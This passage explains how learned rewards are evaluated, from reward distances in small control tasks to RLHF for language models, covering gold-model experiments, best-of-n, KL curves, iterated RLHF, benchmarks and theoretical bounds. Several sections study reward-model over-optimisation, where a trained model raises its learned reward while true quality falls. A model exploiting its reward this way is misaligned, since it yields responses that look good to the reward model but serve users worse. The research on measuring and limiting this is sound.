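A STARC distance can be calculated exactly only in small tasks, where planning is also quick and gives the normalised return directly. In a small task like the delivery world, the distance can add information about other ways of using the reward, but there is little reason to use it instead of the normalised return.

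In large tasks, the distances can save a lot of computation when there are many candidate rewards. Gleave and colleagues could calculate a rough EPIC distance in 17 seconds on a simple task, and in their maze the distance closely followed policy regret throughout reward learning. Discarding candidates with very large distances is reasonable if the coverage is broad and the measure suits the task, but EPIC's result in Bouncing Balls shows that this can still reject a good reward. The remaining candidates still need trained policies, because no value of these measures corresponds to a normalised return of 0.9.

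Reward distances are most useful alongside the policy score when the environment may change. Gleave and colleagues could not have predicted from the score in the original maze how a reward would perform after the wall moved. If the transitions will stay the same, DARD or STARC is the better choice for learned rewards, since neither depends much on the rewards the model assigns to impossible transitions.

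## Language models, where no optimal policy is known

Developers also train chatbots on learned rewards, but they can't score the result the way Knox and colleagues score a van. For a language model, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response, so an episode consists of one decision. The learned reward is a neural network, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Nobody can write down the true reward for answering arbitrary questions, and nobody knows the best possible responses. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible responses of 20 tokens.

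### Random text is a useless baseline

Calculating the normalised return also requires a uniformly random policy as the zero point. For a language model, that policy picks every token at random and produces gibberish, so almost any real model looks excellent by comparison.

Suppose that people rate gibberish at −100 and the best possible responses at 10. The starting model, which has learned to imitate human-written answers but has not yet trained on preferences, averages 6. (These numbers are invented.)

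| Policy | Mean rating | Score with random text as 0 | Score with the starting model as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on reward A | 8 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Trained on reward B | 7 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Starting model | 6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Trained on reward C | 4 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

Reward C made the model worse, but it still passes the usual threshold of 0.9 when random text is the baseline. When the starting model is the baseline, C's score is negative, and the difference between A and B is easy to see.

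The last column still depends on the rating of 10, which nobody knows in practice. Researchers therefore usually report only the gain over the starting model. A gain of 2 shows that training helped, but it could be half of the possible improvement or a hundredth of it.

### Substitutes for the true reward and the optimum

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and labelled pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised responses for the small models and scored the results with the gold one. Simulated preferences in the delivery world use the same design, which makes it practical to repeat measurements many times.

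A high gold score does not show that people would like the responses. If human labellers favour answers that only look right, a gold model fitted to their choices will score those answers highly, and they will count as successes in the experiment. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, which would make the learned reward look better than it is.

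Another option is to ask a person or a strong language model which of two responses is better, the trained model's or an opponent's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's response is chosen. It depends on the opponent and doesn't measure how much better the responses are, so a model whose responses are all very slightly better than the opponent's has a win rate of 100%. If the judge is a language model, people may also disagree with its choices.

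Best-of-$n$ selection doesn't train the starting model any further. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The optimum is the response with the highest gold score among the $n$. Suppose four responses have gold scores of 2, 5, 6 and 9. A random choice averages 5.5, so a learned reward that picks the 6 achieves $(6-5.5)/(9-5.5)\approx0.14$ of the possible gain. But because best-of-$n$ considers only a small sample, it doesn't test the learned reward on responses that the starting model would hardly ever write, and training can make such responses common.

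To include those, experimenters plot the gold score against the distance between the trained model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. If every response the trained model gives is 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start, the distance is $\log 1000\approx6.9$. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 responses and 10 for 60,000. The highest point of such a curve is the best result that one learned reward and one method achieved, which may be far below the best possible. Distances are also not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ does for the same gain.

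### Over-optimisation

When Gao and colleagues optimised harder, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold score first rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the starting model's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they wear off. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The score would fall back to 0 only with about 200 billion responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula.

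Random error in the learned reward can't explain the fall. If the learned reward were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, responses 4 points above average by the learned reward would, on average, be 2 points above average by the gold score. The gold score would rise more slowly than the learned reward, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

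Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the labels barely better than chance. A common safeguard, which subtracts from the learned reward a penalty for distance from the initial model, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model itself to the preference labels, much as an agent can act directly on an advantage learned from preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning to such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. A correction for length did not prevent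 over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the peak of the gold curve depends on the number of comparisons $M$. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their learned models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If this trend continued, achieving the same improvement again would require increasing $M$ from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion.

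That projection is fragile, because a formula with plain $\log M$ fits almost as well. For the smallest reward model without label noise, the two formulas explain 99.0% and 99.2% of the variation, and under $\log M$ the same improvement would need only 150 million comparisons. The square root is more clearly the better fit for the larger models. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested either formula with human preferences or with trained policies. They also located each peak using the gold score, which developers don't have in practice.

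### Repeating the training with fresh preferences

Developers try to limit over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons and fitting a new reward model between rounds of training, much as Christiano and colleagues did with simulated robots. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter language model and learned reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round they added gold labels for 1,000 prompts, then trained for 6,000 steps. They ran one method with four seeds and the others with eight.

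In the first round, gold scores fell below zero beyond a distance of about 200. By the fourth round, models that began each round from the starting model kept positive scores even at large distances. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed, although most methods improved little after the third round and some over-optimisation always remained.

Fitting each reward model to all the comparisons so far worked best. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the extra data probably explain much of the advantage. Fresh data seem to help as well, since using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, although that method had only four seeds. The first round may also be unusually easy to beat, because 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they began to learn much.

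Where training restarted mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last trained model, the mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarting from a blend of the old and new weights improved the mean in every round, but seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover. A developer who does only one run might get one of those seeds. The published curves make such seeds harder to notice because they average the seeds within bands of distance, so a seed affects only the bands it reaches.

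### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

Training a language model is expensive, so developers would like to choose a reward model by its accuracy on labelled responses. In control tasks, policies trained with highly accurate reward models could still behave terribly, but the evidence for language models is more mixed.

The best evidence in favour comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each for best-of-16 selection on seven standard tests of language models. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. The 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the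 reward models were independent, but it should be wider because Malik and colleagues trained many of them from the same few base models and datasets.

The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Poor reward models led to poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models that scored about as well as the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because Malik and colleagues had built them from a different base model than the one they were training. A mismatch in training prompts also worsened results.

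They reported the best checkpoint over a variety of settings, which inflates the results and may hide differences between reward models. Their conclusion that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning seems reasonable for ordinary reward models.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its rankings of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. All these figures are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from only six reward models. If so, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the results don't establish whether the benchmarks are useful.

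### A reward model must also separate responses

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why an accurate reward model can still train a language model poorly. Reinforcement learning samples responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the language model has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

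For instance, suppose a model gives three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both have perfect accuracy, but the variance of the rewards is 2,500 times smaller in the second case. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

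so the minimum time is about 14 times longer with the second reward model. Multiplying its scores by 50 would solve the problem here. It would not help if the reward model already used its whole range on responses that the language model almost never writes. The exact planner in the delivery world would be unaffected, since it always finds the best move, however small the margin.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model as the gold standard and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of comparisons between the language model's own responses and comparisons from a standard dataset. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. For each of the six, the table gives the variance of its rewards, adjusted for scale, and its accuracy.

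| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, own responses | Accuracy, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold scores improved the language model much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. During the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the gold scores directly, much as Knox and colleagues had found with Q-learning agents. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under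 learned rewards and sometimes fell.

These correlations appear to rest on six reward models, with three training runs each. The 95% intervals are about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation with variance and −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation with accuracy. Razin and colleagues built one of the six to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which lowers the correlation with accuracy. They acknowledge that this correlation could be different for another set of reward models. The experiment shows that accuracy can be misleading, but not that it usually is.

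They also tried four public reward models on several language models, and none was best for all of them. Training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest gain in that model's own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the gold scores did not rise to match. For best-of-$n$, by contrast, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because selection uses only the order of the rewards. This fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-$n$.

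### When theory can guarantee near-optimal responses

Experiments with gold models measure gains over the starting model, but theorists can define the gap to an optimal policy even if nobody can compute that policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived limits on this gap, which is the same quantity as policy regret. They assume that people choose by the logistic formula, that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features with values between 0 and 1, and that training finds the exact optimum of its objective. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

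$$\text{reward model: }\ \beta D+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\ \beta D+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Here $n$ is now the number of comparisons, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, $D$ is the KL distance from the starting model to an optimal policy, and $d_P$ is the number of features that describe the policy.

The term $\beta D$ remains however much data the developer collects, because the penalty keeps the model from reaching the optimum. If the starting model gives the best response a probability of $10^{-20}$, then $D\approx46$, and keeping $\beta D$ below 0.05 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.001. With 100 features and the omitted constants set to 1, the reward model needs 40,000 comparisons to reduce its other term to 0.05. DPO needs 2 million, because a weak penalty makes its other term larger. The true constants could change these numbers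 greatly, especially if the comparisons rarely vary in some important feature.

The result also changes if no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, because the limit for the reward model then gains a constant error that more data can't remove. For DPO, the extra error is multiplied by $\beta$, so a developer can reduce it by weakening the penalty as the dataset grows. This gives DPO a theoretical advantage, though it still depends on exact optimisation.

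A trained model may be close to the optimum yet only slightly better than the starting model. If the starting model's mean true reward is 0.8 and the highest achievable is 1, a gap of 0.1 from the optimum means that training achieved only half of the possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues reach a far more pessimistic result by dropping the assumption about features. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a comparison between two responses provides no information about any third. They prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

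$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL distance and $p$ is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p=1$ and no limit on distance, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations. The best of $10^{100}$ responses would be about 21 standard deviations above average. Closing 90% of that gap would take roughly $10^{80}$ comparisons.

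Real responses are not independent, because a reward model that has learned to detect one arithmetic mistake can often detect others. But nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum equals how much people value a response, so the guarantee of Nika and colleagues does not apply to any deployed chatbot.
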